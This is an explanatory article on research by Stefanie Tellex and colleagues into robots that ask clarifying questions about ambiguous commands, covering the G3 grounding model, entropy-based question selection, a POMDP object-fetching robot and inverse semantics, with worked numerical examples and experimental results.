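# Stefanie Tellex and colleagues on robots that ask questions about ambiguous commands

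## How can a robot tell which part of a command it does not understand?

In robotics, clarifying dialog is an exchange in which a robot asks a person about a command before acting on it. The usual reason is ambiguous reference, when words fail to pick out one thing in the world. For example, someone tells a robotic forklift in a warehouse to "Move the pallet from the truck" when two pallets are in view. A human driver would ask which one. Before a robot can do the same, it needs a numerical measure to identify "the pallet", rather than "the truck" or "move", as the unclear part. In 2013 Robin Deits, Stefanie Tellex and four co-authors published a method for this in "Clarifying Commands with Information-Theoretic Human-Robot Dialog", in the *Journal of Human-Robot Interaction*.

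The two pallets would be a problem even for a forklift with perfect eyesight, because the phrase fits both. A different kind of doubt comes from the forklift's sensing. In *Understanding Natural Language Commands for Robotic Navigation and Mobile Manipulation*, Tellex, Kollar and colleagues (2011) gave their forklift a map that holds each object's location, shape and name, but not its material. If a person asks for "the metal crate", the robot cannot check "metal" against the map, even if the warehouse has only one crate and anyone standing nearby would find the phrase clear.

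The forklift already had an interface that avoided both difficulties. Tellex (2020) told a summer school in *Towards Complex Language in Partially Observed Environments* that the operator used a tablet to circle the pallet to pick up and the place to put it. Language is quicker for many purposes but much less uniform. Her group showed people on the internet a short clip of the forklift at work and asked for a command that would produce the same action. No two of the 50 or 100 commands they collected for one clip were alike. Hardly any were wrong, but people had chosen different words and included different amounts of detail.

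The dialog work grew out of that project over about two years. Tellex was the project's technical lead as a postdoctoral researcher at MIT and is now a full professor at Brown University, according to Brown CS News' *Stefanie Tellex Has Been Promoted To Full Professor* (2025). The 2011 paper introduced the underlying model, the Generalized Grounding Graph or G3, and ended by suggesting that the model's confidence scores could help a robot find the confusing parts of a command and ask about them.

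The team worked out how a robot can use an answer before it worked on how the robot should ask the question. *Toward a Probabilistic Approach to Acquiring Information from Human Partners Using Language* (Tellex, Thaker and colleagues, 2012), a short report from January of that year, describes an example in which a person says "Pick up the pallet", the robot replies "Which one?" and the person answers "The one that has boxes". Based on the command alone, a pallet of tires scored slightly higher than the pallet of boxes, but with the answer added, the robot chose the boxes. The method depends on working out which phrases refer to the same thing, and the team tested that step on commands containing words like "it". Linking the phrases changed 31 of the robot's groundings and corrected 13 of them. Many of the other changes only swapped one wrong object for another, or involved phrases such as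 "the tire pallet" that fit more than one object. Linking phrases can't resolve that kind of ambiguity, and the team noted that the robot could ask a question instead.

Tellex and colleagues initially left open how the robot should choose its question. Soon afterwards, in *Toward Information Theoretic Human-Robot Dialog* (July 2012), Tellex, Thaker and colleagues derived a separate estimate of the robot's uncertainty about each phrase in a command, so that the robot could ask about the phrase it was least sure of. In the 2013 article, Deits, Tellex, Pratiksha Thaker, Dimitar Simeonov, Thomas Kollar and Nicholas Roy widened the range of questions and added another rule for choosing among them. Deits and Tellex contributed equally to the article.

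### From a sentence to a score

G3 starts with a parser, which breaks the command into a tree of phrases and labels each phrase as an event (something to do), an object, a place or a path. The worked example from 2011, "Put the pallet on the truck", is split into the verb "Put", the object "the pallet", the relation "on" and the object "the truck", and the tree shows that "on the truck" is where the pallet should end up. In "Go to the pallet on the truck", the words "on the truck" identify which pallet is meant, so the tree and the model built from it have a different shape. G3 builds a new graph for each command, whereas earlier systems for following instructions used one flat structure for every command.

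This commits the robot to whatever tree the parser produces, even if that tree is wrong. In "Move the pallet from the truck," for example, "from the truck" could describe the movement or identify the pallet. The 2011 system used a single tree, so any doubt the robot measures is limited to that one reading of the grammar. The team listed reasoning over several possible parses as future work.

Each piece of the tree then gets a grounding variable, written γ. A grounding is the object, place, path or action in the world that a phrase refers to. "Put the pallet on the truck" has four of these variables. γ₂ and γ₄ range over the objects on the map, γ₃ over places, and γ₁ over sequences of actions the forklift could take. The robot interprets the command by choosing a value for each variable.

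Each piece also has a correspondence variable, φ, which is true if the proposed grounding matches the words and false if it doesn't. This variable makes training feasible. If a model assigned probabilities directly to groundings given the words, those probabilities would have to sum to one, which would require adding up scores over every combination of objects and every feasible motion of the forklift, and doing so again for each new scene. With φ, the model estimates only whether the words match a proposed grounding, so there are just two scores to add up, one for true and one for false.

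The score for a complete interpretation is a product of these small judgements. Write Γ for the whole set of groundings and Φ for the whole set of correspondence variables. Then:

p(Φ = true | command, Γ) = p(φ₁ | "Put", γ₁, γ₂, γ₃) × p(φ₂ | "the pallet", γ₂) × p(φ₃ | "on", γ₃, γ₄) × p(φ₄ | "the truck", γ₄)

with every φ on the right set to true. In general each factor has the form p(φᵢ | λᵢ, γᵢ, …), where λᵢ stands for the words of one phrase and the dots for whichever other groundings the grammar connects to it. The factor for "the truck" involves one object and nothing else. The factor for "on" involves a place and the truck, and ignores the verb. Because the factors are local in this way, what the model learns about "on" from one command carries over to any other command that contains it.

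Each factor contains a weighted sum of yes-or-no features. Whether one object physically supports another matters for "on" but not for "near" or "past", so Tellex and colleagues used a feature that is true only if one object supports the other and the phrase contains "on". Training can then give that pairing a large weight. They paired every geometric test with every word in their data, sorting continuous quantities like distance into bins, which produced 147,274 features. To match nouns with objects, such as "the wheel skid" with an object labeled "tires" and "pallet", the system also estimates how closely the words are related, using the lexical database WordNet and the tags that people put on millions of Flickr photographs.

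The training data came from 45 people who wrote commands for 22 videos of a simulated forklift. The team marked by hand which object or place each phrase referred to, which gave them correct matches. For incorrect matches, they paired phrases with groundings at random. Some phrases were ambiguous, however, so a random pairing could also be correct. For example, "the pallet" was often paired with another pallet, which also fit the phrase. The team relabelled such cases as correct.

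That was surely the right decision about what "the pallet" means. It also affects dialog, because the model is now trained to give *every* pallet a high match score for "the pallet". A high score for one pallet therefore doesn't indicate whether there is another.

On new scenes, the trained model was 86% accurate at classifying whether words matched a grounding. It did best on objects (91%) and worst on places (70%), where phrases like "just to the right of the furthest skid of tires" depend on a point of view that its features did not capture.

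The system then searches for the groundings with the highest score. The number of combinations grows quickly as objects and possible movements are added, so the system uses beam search, which keeps only a fixed number of the best candidates at each stage. The 2011 version kept twenty candidates for each phrase, and the 2013 version kept ten. The system scores objects and places first, then uses the ones it kept to search the much larger space of action sequences.

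### Low confidence and high entropy

In the simplest method, Metric 1 (confidence), the robot takes the best grounding it has found for each phrase and asks about the phrase whose grounding has the lowest match probability.

A 2011 experiment gave some reason to expect this to work. Tellex and colleagues had the simulated forklift carry out commands and asked people whether it had done what each command said. Among commands that the team had parsed by hand, viewers accepted 47% of the results over the whole test set and 63% for the 30 commands whose plans the model had rated most probable. The model's probabilities therefore gave some indication of when the robot was right, and the team suggested using them to decide when it should ask for confirmation.

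But a match score belongs to one phrase and one candidate. It can't register a rival that fits equally well, and with two pallets the rival is the whole problem. Metric 2 uses entropy instead, a measure of uncertainty from information theory. If a phrase could refer to any of several objects g, each with probability p(g), its entropy in bits is:

H = −Σ p(g) log₂ p(g)

Under Metric 2 (entropy), the robot asks about the phrase whose possible groundings have the highest entropy. Entropy is zero when one object has all the probability, and for a given number of objects it is highest when they are all equally likely. Two equally likely objects give 1 bit and four give 2 bits, while a 90/10 split between two objects gives about 0.47 bits.

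The formula uses probabilities over objects, which the correspondence variable let the model avoid computing. Computing them exactly would bring back the sum over every combination of objects and actions, so the robot estimates them from the candidates that survived the beam search. For each object a phrase might refer to, it adds up the scores of all the surviving interpretations that use that object, then divides by the total so that the results sum to one. This division assumes that every candidate was equally likely before the person spoke.

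Here is an invented case. The forklift hears "Move the pallet from the truck". It can see pallets A and B, a truck, and a trailer that fits the word "truck" rather badly. Suppose four interpretations survive:

| Interpretation | Score |
|---|---|
| pallet A, truck | 0.36 |
| pallet B, truck | 0.36 |
| pallet A, trailer | 0.04 |
| pallet B, trailer | 0.04 |

The scores total 0.80. Interpretations with pallet A account for 0.40 and those with pallet B for the other 0.40, so "the pallet" splits 50/50 and has an entropy of 1 bit. "The truck" splits 0.72 to 0.08, or 90/10, and has an entropy of 0.47 bits. Of the two noun phrases, the robot should ask about the pallet.

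The two metrics come apart most clearly when both kinds of doubt occur in one command. Imagine that the person says "Put the metal crate on the pallet". There is one crate in the warehouse, and since the robot can't check "metal", the crate matches its phrase at only 0.4. There are two pallets, and each matches "the pallet" at 0.9. Looking at each phrase by itself:

| Phrase | Match probabilities | Best match (Metric 1) | After normalising | Entropy (Metric 2) |
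|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the metal crate" | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 | 0 bits |
| "the pallet" | 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 bit |

Under Metric 1, the robot asks about the crate. The person confirms that they mean the only crate there is, which doesn't help the robot choose a pallet. Under Metric 2, the robot asks about the pallet, which it can't identify on its own.

Under Metric 2, a sensing limitation matters only when it leaves the robot unable to choose between objects. If a wooden crate is added to the scene and both crates match "the metal crate" at 0.4, normalising gives each a probability of 0.5, and the phrase's entropy rises from zero to 1 bit. The robot's inability to detect metal made no difference when there was only one crate, but now it prevents the robot from telling which crate is meant. Metric 2 reflects this without a separate test of what the sensors can detect.

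The normalising step discards how well the candidates fit in absolute terms. Two pallets that match at 0.9 each and two that match at 0.09 each both give an entropy of 1 bit. A lone candidate always gives zero, however badly it fits. Entropy therefore measures the robot's doubt among the candidates it has considered, not whether any of them is right. It doesn't account for anything missing from the map or dropped by the beam search.

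Suppose the metal crate is behind the truck, where the forklift has not seen it, and the only crate in view is wooden. The entropy of "the metal crate" is zero, so a robot that relied on Metric 2 would have no reason to ask before taking the wrong crate. The match score of 0.4 is the only sign of a problem, and it is a poor one because the correct crate would also have scored 0.4. A low score can also result from too little training data. The word "parallel" appeared only twice in the 2011 training commands, and Tellex and colleagues thought that was probably too few examples for the model to learn it, so an unambiguous command that used the word could score badly.

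## Which question should the robot ask, and how much did the answers help?

Once the robot has found a phrase it is unsure about, it has to decide what to ask. Deits, Tellex and colleagues gave their robot three types of question. A yes-or-no question checks whether a phrase refers to a particular object, for example "Do the words 'the pallet' refer to this pallet?" A targeted question is an open question about one phrase, such as "What do the words 'the pallet' refer to?" With a reset question, the robot asks the person to rephrase the whole command.

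An open question can get the robot much more information than a yes-or-no question. If eight pallets are equally likely, a good description identifies the right one in a single reply, but a robot that asks about one pallet at a time may need seven questions. Identifying the pallet takes 3 bits of information, and the first yes-or-no question, which has a one-in-eight chance of a "yes", yields about 0.54 bits on average.

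People in the robot's position also seem to prefer open questions. In *Decision-Theoretic Question Generation for Situated Reference Resolution* (2021), Gervits, Kadomatsu and colleagues analysed a study in which 22 people steered a virtual robot around a spacecraft, putting away tools with unfamiliar names and typing messages to an experimenter. Half of their messages were open questions, beginning with words like "what" or "where", and 15% were yes-or-no questions. They needed 1.72 questions on average to clear up an ambiguity. But these people could understand whatever the experimenter wrote back. The forklift often can't, though it is very unlikely to misunderstand a plain "yes".

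### Choosing a question by its effect on the action

Metrics 1 and 2 both pick out a doubtful phrase, without considering whether the answer would change what the robot does. Metric 3 (event entropy) is meant to fix that. For each yes-or-no question it could ask, the robot works out how uncertain it would be about its action after a "yes" and after a "no", and weights the two by the chance of each answer:

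expected action entropy = p(yes) × H(action | yes) + p(no) × H(action | no)

The chance of a "yes" is the probability the robot already gives to that phrase referring to that object. The robot asks the question with the lowest total.

In an invented example, a robotic forklift hears "Pick up the pallet you took off the truck". It gives pallet A a probability of 0.7 and pallet B 0.3. Three trucks are equally likely, and the robot has no record of which truck held which pallet.

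The entropy of "the truck" is log₂ 3, or about 1.585 bits, and that of "the pallet" is 0.881 bits, so under Metric 2 the robot asks about a truck. A yes-or-no answer can't remove all 1.585 bits, since a "no" leaves two possible trucks. But the expected reduction is still 0.918 bits, compared with 0.881 for a question about pallet A, so the truck also looks like the better subject by expected reduction.

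The trouble is that the forklift isn't going to do anything with the truck. Whichever truck the person meant, the robot has to pick up A or B, and it knows no more about which than it did before:

| Question | Chance of "yes" | Action entropy after "yes" | Action entropy after "no" | Expected action entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it this truck? | 1/3 | 0.881 bits | 0.881 bits | 0.881 bits |
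| Is it pallet A? | 0.7 | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |

Under Metric 3 the robot asks about pallet A, and either answer identifies the right pallet. A question about pallet B would work equally well. If the robot had a record of which truck each pallet came from, the answer to the truck question would change its probabilities for the pallets, and the calculation would include that benefit when evaluating the question.

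The team could compute this only for yes-or-no questions, because an open question has no fixed list of answers. To average over the answers to "What do the words 'the pallet' refer to?", the robot would have to predict everything a person might say, assign each reply a probability, and reinterpret the command with each one added. So for targeted questions like this one, the robot had to choose which phrase to ask about based on the phrase's confidence or entropy.

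In *Information-Theoretic Dialog to Improve Spatial-Semantic Representations*, Hemachandra and Walter also used only yes-or-no questions, because this made the information gain easier to model. Their robotic wheelchair learns a map of a building while a guide shows it around, and it asks questions like "Is the lounge near the conference room?"

Language models can now guess at the missing answers. *CLAIM* (Yang, Zhao and Dou, 2026) applies the idea to unclear requests made to chatbots. Several language models answer the same request, and the system groups their answers by meaning and computes the entropy across the groups. It then writes candidate questions, simulates a user's reply to each, has the models answer again, and keeps the question that lowers the entropy most. This works for open questions, but each question's score depends on a single simulated reply, while Metric 3 averages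 over both possible answers. A question can therefore score well because the simulated user happened to say something helpful.

Other systems average over several possible answers. In *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025), a robot generates several possible replies to each candidate question and computes how uncertain it would be about the person's goal after each one. In *BED-LLM* (2025), Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues used a language model to predict the answer under each hypothesis, but their questions still had a fixed set of possible answers. In 20 Questions, their method raised the success rate by an average of 37.4 percentage points over simply prompting the model to ask.

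Choudhury and colleagues also allowed for answers that are uncertain even when the truth is known. Suppose the hidden answer in the game is a famous person, and the candidate question is whether that person prefers thrash metal to death metal. The reply reveals next to nothing, even though it is hard to predict, because someone who knew who the person was would find it almost as hard to predict. They therefore take the uncertainty about the reply and subtract the uncertainty that would remain if the hidden answer were known. Metric 3 omits this subtraction because it assumes every answer is correct.

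### Using the answer

The robot treats a "yes" or "no" as a hard constraint. After a "yes", it discards every interpretation in which the phrase refers to something else, and after a "no", it discards every interpretation that uses the object it asked about.

This is very effective if the person is right, but the robot can't recover if they are wrong. Suppose people answer correctly nine times out of ten, and the person says "no" to pallet A in the example above. The probability that they meant A is still 0.07 / (0.07 + 0.27), or about 21%, but the forklift would treat it as zero. *Knowing When to Yield* (2026) makes a related criticism of research on correcting robots, which normally assumes that the human guidance is useful.

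Hemachandra and Walter used a softer rule. Their model assigns each region of the map a probability of a "yes" answer, based on how well the region fits the spatial relation in the question. The robot then uses the guide's answer to raise or lower each region's probability. This suits a question like "Is the lounge near me?", because "near" has no exact boundary. In one of their experiments, the guide had said "The lounge is down the hallway", and five such questions raised the robot's probability for one region from 14% to 99%.

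Open answers take more work because the robot has to build a grounding graph for the answer, as it did for the command, and then look for phrases in the two that refer to the same thing, which is called coreference. If the command was "Pick up the pallet" and the answer is "The one near the truck", then "the pallet" and "the one" should share a single grounding variable. Once the robot has merged them, the object it chooses has to fit both descriptions.

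For example, suppose pallets A and B both match "the pallet" at 0.9, and the model scores A at 0.8 and B at 0.2 for being near the truck. Multiplying gives 0.72 and 0.18, which normalise to 0.8 and 0.2. The entropy drops from 1 bit to 0.72 bits. The person may have had no doubt about which pallet they meant, but the robot is still unsure because its model of "near" gives B a score of 0.2.

Tellex and colleagues found that existing coreference software, mostly built for newspaper articles, did badly on forklift commands, so they trained their own. Their software uses the words in two phrases to predict whether they refer to the same thing. It then makes the links consistent, so if the first phrase matches the second and the second matches the third, all three are joined. This step can spread a mistake. If the software links "the one" to "the pallet" and also, wrongly, to "the truck", the robot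 has to find a single object that is both the pallet and the truck.

The software had an F-score of 0.889 on commands alone. This score combines the share of its links that were right with the share of the true links it found, and a perfect score is 1. The score fell to 0.793 on commands paired with questions and answers, so the software was less reliable on the material that a clarifying dialog produces.

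### Tests with a simulated forklift

For the 2013 article, the team used two sets of commands for a simulated forklift, one with 21 deliberately ambiguous commands and the other with 81 commands from crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online. The team checked the parses by hand, so the results leave out mistakes that an automatic parser would have made. Crowdworkers also answered the open questions, but the team simulated the answers to yes-or-no questions and made them always correct.

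The table shows the results for the 81 crowdsourced commands, with the robot asking three yes-or-no questions about each:

| How the robot chose its questions | Objects correct | Actions correct |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 55% | 33% |
| At random | 67% | 36% |
| Metric 2 (entropy) | 83% | 42% |
| Metric 3 (event entropy) | 77% | 44% |

Questions chosen by Metric 2 improved object accuracy by 28 points, while random questions improved it by 12. So any correct answer helps, but the choice of question accounts for more than half of the gain. This is good evidence that the entropy estimate identifies which parts of a command actually confuse the robot, even though the robot computes it from only the few candidates that remain after its search.

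It makes sense that Metric 2 did better than Metric 3 on objects, because under Metric 3 the robot ignores any object that doesn't affect its action. In the example with the three trucks, it would ask about the pallet and take the right action, but still get "the truck" wrong two times out of three. The object score counts the wrong truck as an error.

Actions are the fairer test of Metric 3, and there it leads by two percentage points, or one or two of the 81 commands. That difference is too small to show that either metric is better for actions. One likely reason for the small lead is that most of the objects people mention to a forklift matter to the action. To follow "Put the pallet on the truck", for example, the robot needs to identify both the pallet and the truck. Commands with more incidental detail, such as which truck a pallet once came from, would separate the two metrics better.

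The small improvement in actions is the more striking result in the table. With Metric 2 the robot got 83% of objects right but only 42% of actions. Part of this gap arises because a command can mention several objects. If a command has two, and the robot gets each right 83% of the time independently, it will get both right about 69% of the time. The rest of the gap is still large and must come from other parts of the command. The yes-or-no questions only concern objects, so the robot can't learn from the answers what "to the right of" means or how to carry out an unfamiliar verb, and the model had already struggled with places in 2011. A robot could therefore identify every object correctly after asking its questions and still put the pallet down in the wrong spot.

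These figures also depend on the assumption that everyone notices the question, can tell which pallet the robot means and answers correctly, so they are probably an upper limit for this version of the system.

A more recent experiment did use real people. For *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain* (2026), Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh showed crowdworkers photographs of everyday objects and a vague instruction such as "bring me a drink". Their system lists each candidate's visual attributes, such as color, shape or printed text, and asks about the attribute with the highest information gain. It breaks ties using a survey of 1,200 people about which attributes are easiest to remember. A typical question is "Which book would you like: the red, orange or white one?"

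This kind of question falls between yes-or-no and open-ended questions. It has few enough possible answers that the system can compute the expected entropy, but one reply can distinguish four objects if they all have different colors. The system identified the right object 88.5% of the time after one question, compared with 79.4% when a vision-language model (a language model that also takes images as input) wrote its own question without constraints.

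That result supports choosing questions by information gain, with some reservations. The researchers didn't test information gain without the survey, so their results don't separate the two contributions. They also compared their system with a model that had to pick a single attribute for itself, which reached only 73.7%. But that model's question about books was "Which color book would you like?", without naming the colors, and naming them may account for part of the difference. The conditions were also favourable, because a single good question could resolve the ambiguity in each scene and objects that the vision model had missed didn't count. Even so, more than one attempt in ten failed. Either the person's reply or the model's interpretation of it could have been wrong, so a robot that treats replies as infallible would sometimes act on a mistake.

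### Why open answers helped less

In the 2013 tests, open questions helped the robot less than yes-or-no questions did. The comparison is uneven, because real people answered the open questions and a simulation that was never wrong answered the yes-or-no ones.

One person, asked what the words "the pallet" referred to, replied with a definition of a pallet. That is a reasonable reading of the question, but the answer was useless to the robot because a definition fits every pallet in the warehouse equally well. Merging it with the command adds the same amount to each candidate's score and leaves the entropy unchanged. A yes-or-no question about one particular pallet prevents this misunderstanding.

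Sometimes the robot misunderstood a good answer. The natural way to distinguish two identical pallets is by position, but the model sometimes confused "left" and "right", so a reply like "the one on the left" could make the robot more confident about the wrong pallet. Tellex and colleagues had already seen this confusion in their January 2012 tests and attributed it to limitations in the system's models of word meaning.

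Coreference errors caused failures at an earlier step. If the software doesn't link the answer to the phrase in the command, the robot gets information about an object but can't connect it to the one it asked about. To measure the effect of these errors, the team tested targeted questions with both automatic and perfect coreference. Even with perfect coreference, the robot could still fail because of an unhelpful answer or a confusion of left and right.

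The robot also needs different things from an open question in the two sets of commands. In a deliberately ambiguous command, the robot may understand every word and lack only the detail that tells two objects apart, which a targeted question asks for. The crowdsourced commands are more mixed. In some of them, the robot can't interpret the person's wording, and an open question gets it more wording from the same person that is no easier to interpret.

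This problem is worst with reset questions, which ask the person to rephrase the whole command without saying which part was unclear. Someone who didn't specify which pallet they meant has no particular reason to do so the second time, and the robot has to interpret a whole new sentence. Some of the rephrasings the team collected were contradictory, so no single interpretation could satisfy all the descriptions the robot had. A reset could still be worthwhile when the original command was badly garbled, since a targeted question about one phrase wouldn't fix the rest.

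Open questions work much better when the questioner can understand the replies. In *GuessingGame*, Hutson, Vennemeyer and colleagues (2025) had one language model try to identify a hidden object by questioning another. It succeeded in 32.1% of games when it could ask only yes-or-no questions, 39.4% when it could ask any question, and 97.4% when it had to ask only open questions. These were language models talking to each other, with no physical scene to interpret and no unexpected replies from people. But the size of the difference suggests that the forklift did better with yes-or-no questions largely because it understood so little of people's answers.

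## When should a robot ask rather than act, and will people understand it?

In the 2013 tests, the forklift asked a set number of questions about each command, whether or not it needed them. Its metrics rank possible questions against each other, so there is always a top question, even when the robot is already nearly sure. Hemachandra and Walter pointed out that the forklift asks straight after the command and never considers whether to ask at all. They gave each of their wheelchair's questions a penalty based on how recently the robot had asked anything and how recently it had asked about the same place. The robot interrupted the tour only when it expected the answer to reduce entropy enough to offset that penalty.

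They chose the weights by hand and thought that these should eventually come from user studies. The units also differ, because entropy is measured in bits and a person's annoyance is not. How many bits justify an interruption depends on the consequences of a mistake, which entropy doesn't measure. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* has the same problem, since its robot compares its entropy directly with a penalty for interrupting that falls with time since the last question.

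### Putting a price on a question

In *Reducing Errors in Object-Fetching Interactions through Social Feedback* (2017), Whitney, Rosen and colleagues put questions and mistakes on a single scale. Tellex led the lab and was one of the five authors. Their robot must hand over whichever of six items on a table a person wants. They treat the task as a POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process), a model for choosing actions when part of the situation is hidden, in this case which item the person wants. The robot keeps a probability for each item and revises it as the person speaks and points.

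The language model is much cruder than G3. It ignores grammar, and each item has a list of words that people might use for it. With the team's settings, a word that is on one item's list but not another's multiplies the odds of the first item against the second by six, provided the lists are equally long. For pointing, the robot assumes that the line from the person's head to their wrist aims at the desired item, with a typical error of 0.15 radians, or about 9 degrees.

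The model treats words like "yes" and "no" separately because their meaning depends on what the robot last asked. It gives a positive word a probability of 0.99 if the robot has just pointed at the right item and 0.01 if the robot has pointed at the wrong one. A "no" is therefore strong evidence, but later evidence can outweigh it, which was not possible in the 2013 system.

The robot can pick an item, which ends the interaction, or point at one and ask "this one?", or wait for the person to say or do more. Each action has a reward:

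| Action | Reward |
|---|---|
| Pick the right item | +10 |
| Pick a wrong item | −12.5 |
| Point and ask | −6 |
| Wait | −1 |

The team based the initial values on how many seconds each action takes, then adjusted them in simulations and a small pilot study until interactions were quick and accurate. They chose −6 because it worked well, without measuring how much people mind being asked.

A simplified, one-step case shows how these rewards tell the robot when to ask. Suppose that only two items are possible, the person always answers truthfully, and the robot can ask one question before it picks. If its probability for the likelier item is p, then picking that item now is worth

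10p − 12.5(1 − p) = 22.5p − 12.5

Asking guarantees the right item but carries a penalty of 6, so it is worth 10 − 6 = 4. Picking is worth the same when the robot's confidence, p, is about 0.73, and below that the robot should ask. Picking is worth only 1 at 60% confidence but 7.75 at 90%, when a question would waste the person's time.

The threshold for asking depends on the penalties for fetching a wrong item and for asking a question. If the penalty for a wrong item were 100 instead of 12.5, the robot should ask unless it was about 95% sure. If the penalty for a question were 12, it should never ask, because even a guess between two equally likely items would score better on average. The entropy of the robot's belief about which item the person wants is the same in all of these cases.

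People may decide in a similar way. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) proposes that they ask when their best available action risks a large loss compared with what they could achieve if they knew everything. In the example, that expected loss is 22.5(1 − p), and the robot should ask when it exceeds the penalty of 6 for asking a question, which gives the same 73% threshold.

Later work applies the rule to other decisions. In *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026), a robot diagnoses its own failure, then either attempts a repair or asks a person first. The calculation allows for wrong or unhelpful answers. If asking a question carries a penalty of 3, a robot whose diagnoses are right 40% of the time expects a total penalty of 7.0 if it acts and 5.4 if it asks, so it should ask. At 80% accuracy the totals are 3.0 and 4.8, so it should act. Raising the penalty for a question from 1 to 6 lowers the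 accuracy below which the robot should ask from 82% to 24%, and at a penalty of 10 it should never ask. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) makes the same kind of comparison for AI assistants.

Whitney and colleagues' robot has a harder calculation than the one-step case because a person could say almost anything next. It samples ten possible responses to each action, simplifies any speech in them to single words, and looks two actions ahead. This lets it account for the benefit of asking and then picking, but it undervalues a question that will need a follow-up. With three equally likely items and truthful answers, asking once and then picking has a value of −3.5, while asking again if the first answer is "no" raises the value to 0. The robot replans after every response, so it can still ask the second question, but it doesn't count that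 possibility when it decides whether to ask the first.

The robot can also learn about one item from an answer about another. In Brown University's *Robot uses social feedback to fetch objects intelligently* (2017), David Whitney gives the example of a person who asks for a wrench when there are two on the table. If the person says "no" to the first, the robot hands over the second without asking again. The "no" makes the first wrench very unlikely, and the word "wrench" still counts in favour of the second, so nobody had to program a rule for this.

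### Sixteen people and a table of spoons

The team tested the method with 16 people and a Baxter, a robot common in industry and research. The table held identical pairs of bowls, markers and spoons. Each person asked for an item 54 times. In 18 of these trials the robot never asked a question, in 18 it always asked at least one and kept asking until it was 95% sure, and in 18 it used the POMDP to decide whether to ask.

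Half the participants had a clear layout and stood 1.22 m from items placed 45 cm apart. At that distance, the model's typical pointing error covers about 18 cm. The others had an ambiguous layout and stood 3.2 m from identical items placed side by side, 15 cm apart. There the same error covers about 48 cm, three times the gap between items, so pointing could do little to distinguish one spoon from the other.

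In the ambiguous layout, the POMDP method was 11.1% more accurate than never asking and not significantly slower. It was also 1.05 seconds faster than always asking. In the clear layout, all three methods were more than 97% accurate, so asking could barely improve accuracy, and always asking took 3.28 seconds longer than the POMDP method. Over both layouts, Whitney and colleagues found their method 2.17 seconds, or 25%, faster than always asking. About three-quarters of that saving came from not asking questions in the clear layout.

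Compared with never asking, asking probably helps more than these figures show. The clock stopped when the robot announced its choice, so the times don't include putting the wrong spoon back and starting again. Eric Rosen, who led the work with Whitney, said the robot should ask in ambiguous cases because mistakes can take up more time than questions do.

The team had expected the robot to be most accurate when it always asked. In the ambiguous layout, however, always asking was slightly less accurate on average than the POMDP method, though the difference was not statistically significant. Speech recognition errors were a likely cause. The team often saw the software transcribe "yes" as "hand" during the trials, and every extra question gave it another chance to make such a mistake.

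In the one-step case, if one answer in ten is lost and the robot has to choose without it, the threshold for asking falls from 73% to about 70%. If one in ten reaches the robot reversed, the threshold falls to about 63%. A robot that hears badly should therefore ask less often, even though it has more to be unsure about. The POMDP's 0.99 reflects an assumption that people answer truthfully and makes very little allowance for mishearing.

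Tellex argues that robots should ask questions because even a good system makes errors. Going from 90% accuracy to 99.9% is very hard, she said in Digital Trends' *Social robots taught to ask for clarification when confused about a command* (2017), but a robot that is 90% accurate fails in one interaction out of ten, which for a daily helper means failing every day. If the robot can ask a question, it can recover. This is a good argument for cases where the robot has some doubt, but a robot that is confident and wrong will pick without asking, even with the POMDP.

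After the trials, six of the 16 participants thought the robot understood phrases like "to the left of", but it did not. When someone asked for "the spoon to the left of the bowl", it picked up only the words "spoon" and "bowl", which matched spoons and bowls equally well. The robot could then ask "this one?", work out the answer and hand over the right spoon, so it seemed to the person to have understood the whole request.

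Whitney and colleagues suggested that asking questions makes a robot seem more competent. Their survey can't confirm this, because each participant filled it in after using all three versions of the robot. Seeming more competent can also be a drawback, because someone who believes the robot understands "left" has no reason to point more carefully or describe the item another way.

The usefulness of a question also depends on what the person can see. *Remote Object Fetching with Descriptive Question Asking* (Brennan, 2019), an undergraduate thesis that Tellex supervised, added questions about attributes, such as "is it blue?" In theory, this reduced the maximum number of questions the robot would need for six objects from five to three. In a small trial with three people at the table, it was slower for two of them. People who could see all the objects usually mentioned whatever set theirs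 apart, so the robot had little left to ask. Brennan then moved the person out of the room, where they couldn't know that there were several similar bowls, and simulated the robot with a web page. The simulated robot retrieved the right bowl in 36 of 45 attempts. Many of the failures occurred because the person answered one question just as the robot began the next, and the robot took the reply as an answer to the second.

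### Choosing words for a listener

A question can be worth asking and still fail because the person misunderstands it. The 2013 forklift built its questions from templates, and a person answered one of them with a definition of a pallet. Tellex, Knepper and colleagues (2014), in *Asking for Help Using Inverse Semantics*, developed a way for a robot to predict how a listener will interpret its words. Their robots asked for physical help rather than clarification, but they too had to identify one object among several in words a person would understand.

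Tellex explains the motivation in *Stefanie Tellex*, a Brown University profile of her work. She suggests that when a robot fails, it could ask people for help "instead of having a technician come in and kick it".

The robots in the 2014 work were assembling an IKEA table in 48 steps, and something went wrong about every two minutes. A motion-capture system tracked every part, robot and person. Before and after each step, the software checked whether the scene matched what the plan required, such as a robot holding a table leg. If it didn't, the software worked out what a person could do to fix the problem, such as handing over a particular leg, and then had to put that action into words.

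The forklift uses G3 to search for the groundings of the words in a command. To make a request, the robot runs G3 in reverse, starting with a fixed action and searching for words to describe it. A small grammar generates the candidate sentences, such as "Give me the white leg". The team called this inverse semantics.

The simplest version, S1, picks the sentence that best matches the desired action. It tends to choose sentences that are too short. Every extra phrase adds a factor to G3's product, and since no factor can be greater than one, a longer description never scores higher than the shorter one it extends. "The white leg" beats "the white leg that is on the black table" even if there are many white legs on the floor.

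The second version, S2, includes a listener. For each candidate sentence, the robot uses G3 to interpret its own words as a person might, and computes the probability that this listener arrives at the intended action:

S2 score = total match score of interpretations with the intended action ÷ total match score of all interpretations

In an invented example, the robot needs the white leg on the black table, and there is another white leg on the floor:

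| Sentence | Match with the intended leg (S1) | Match with the other leg | Chance of the right leg (S2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Give me the white leg" | 0.90 | 0.90 | 50% |
| "Give me the white leg that is on the black table" | 0.72 | 0.09 | 89% |

S1 chooses the first sentence and S2 the second. The robot uses the same division that turned match scores into probabilities for Metric 2, but now applies it to a listener's uncertainty instead of its own.

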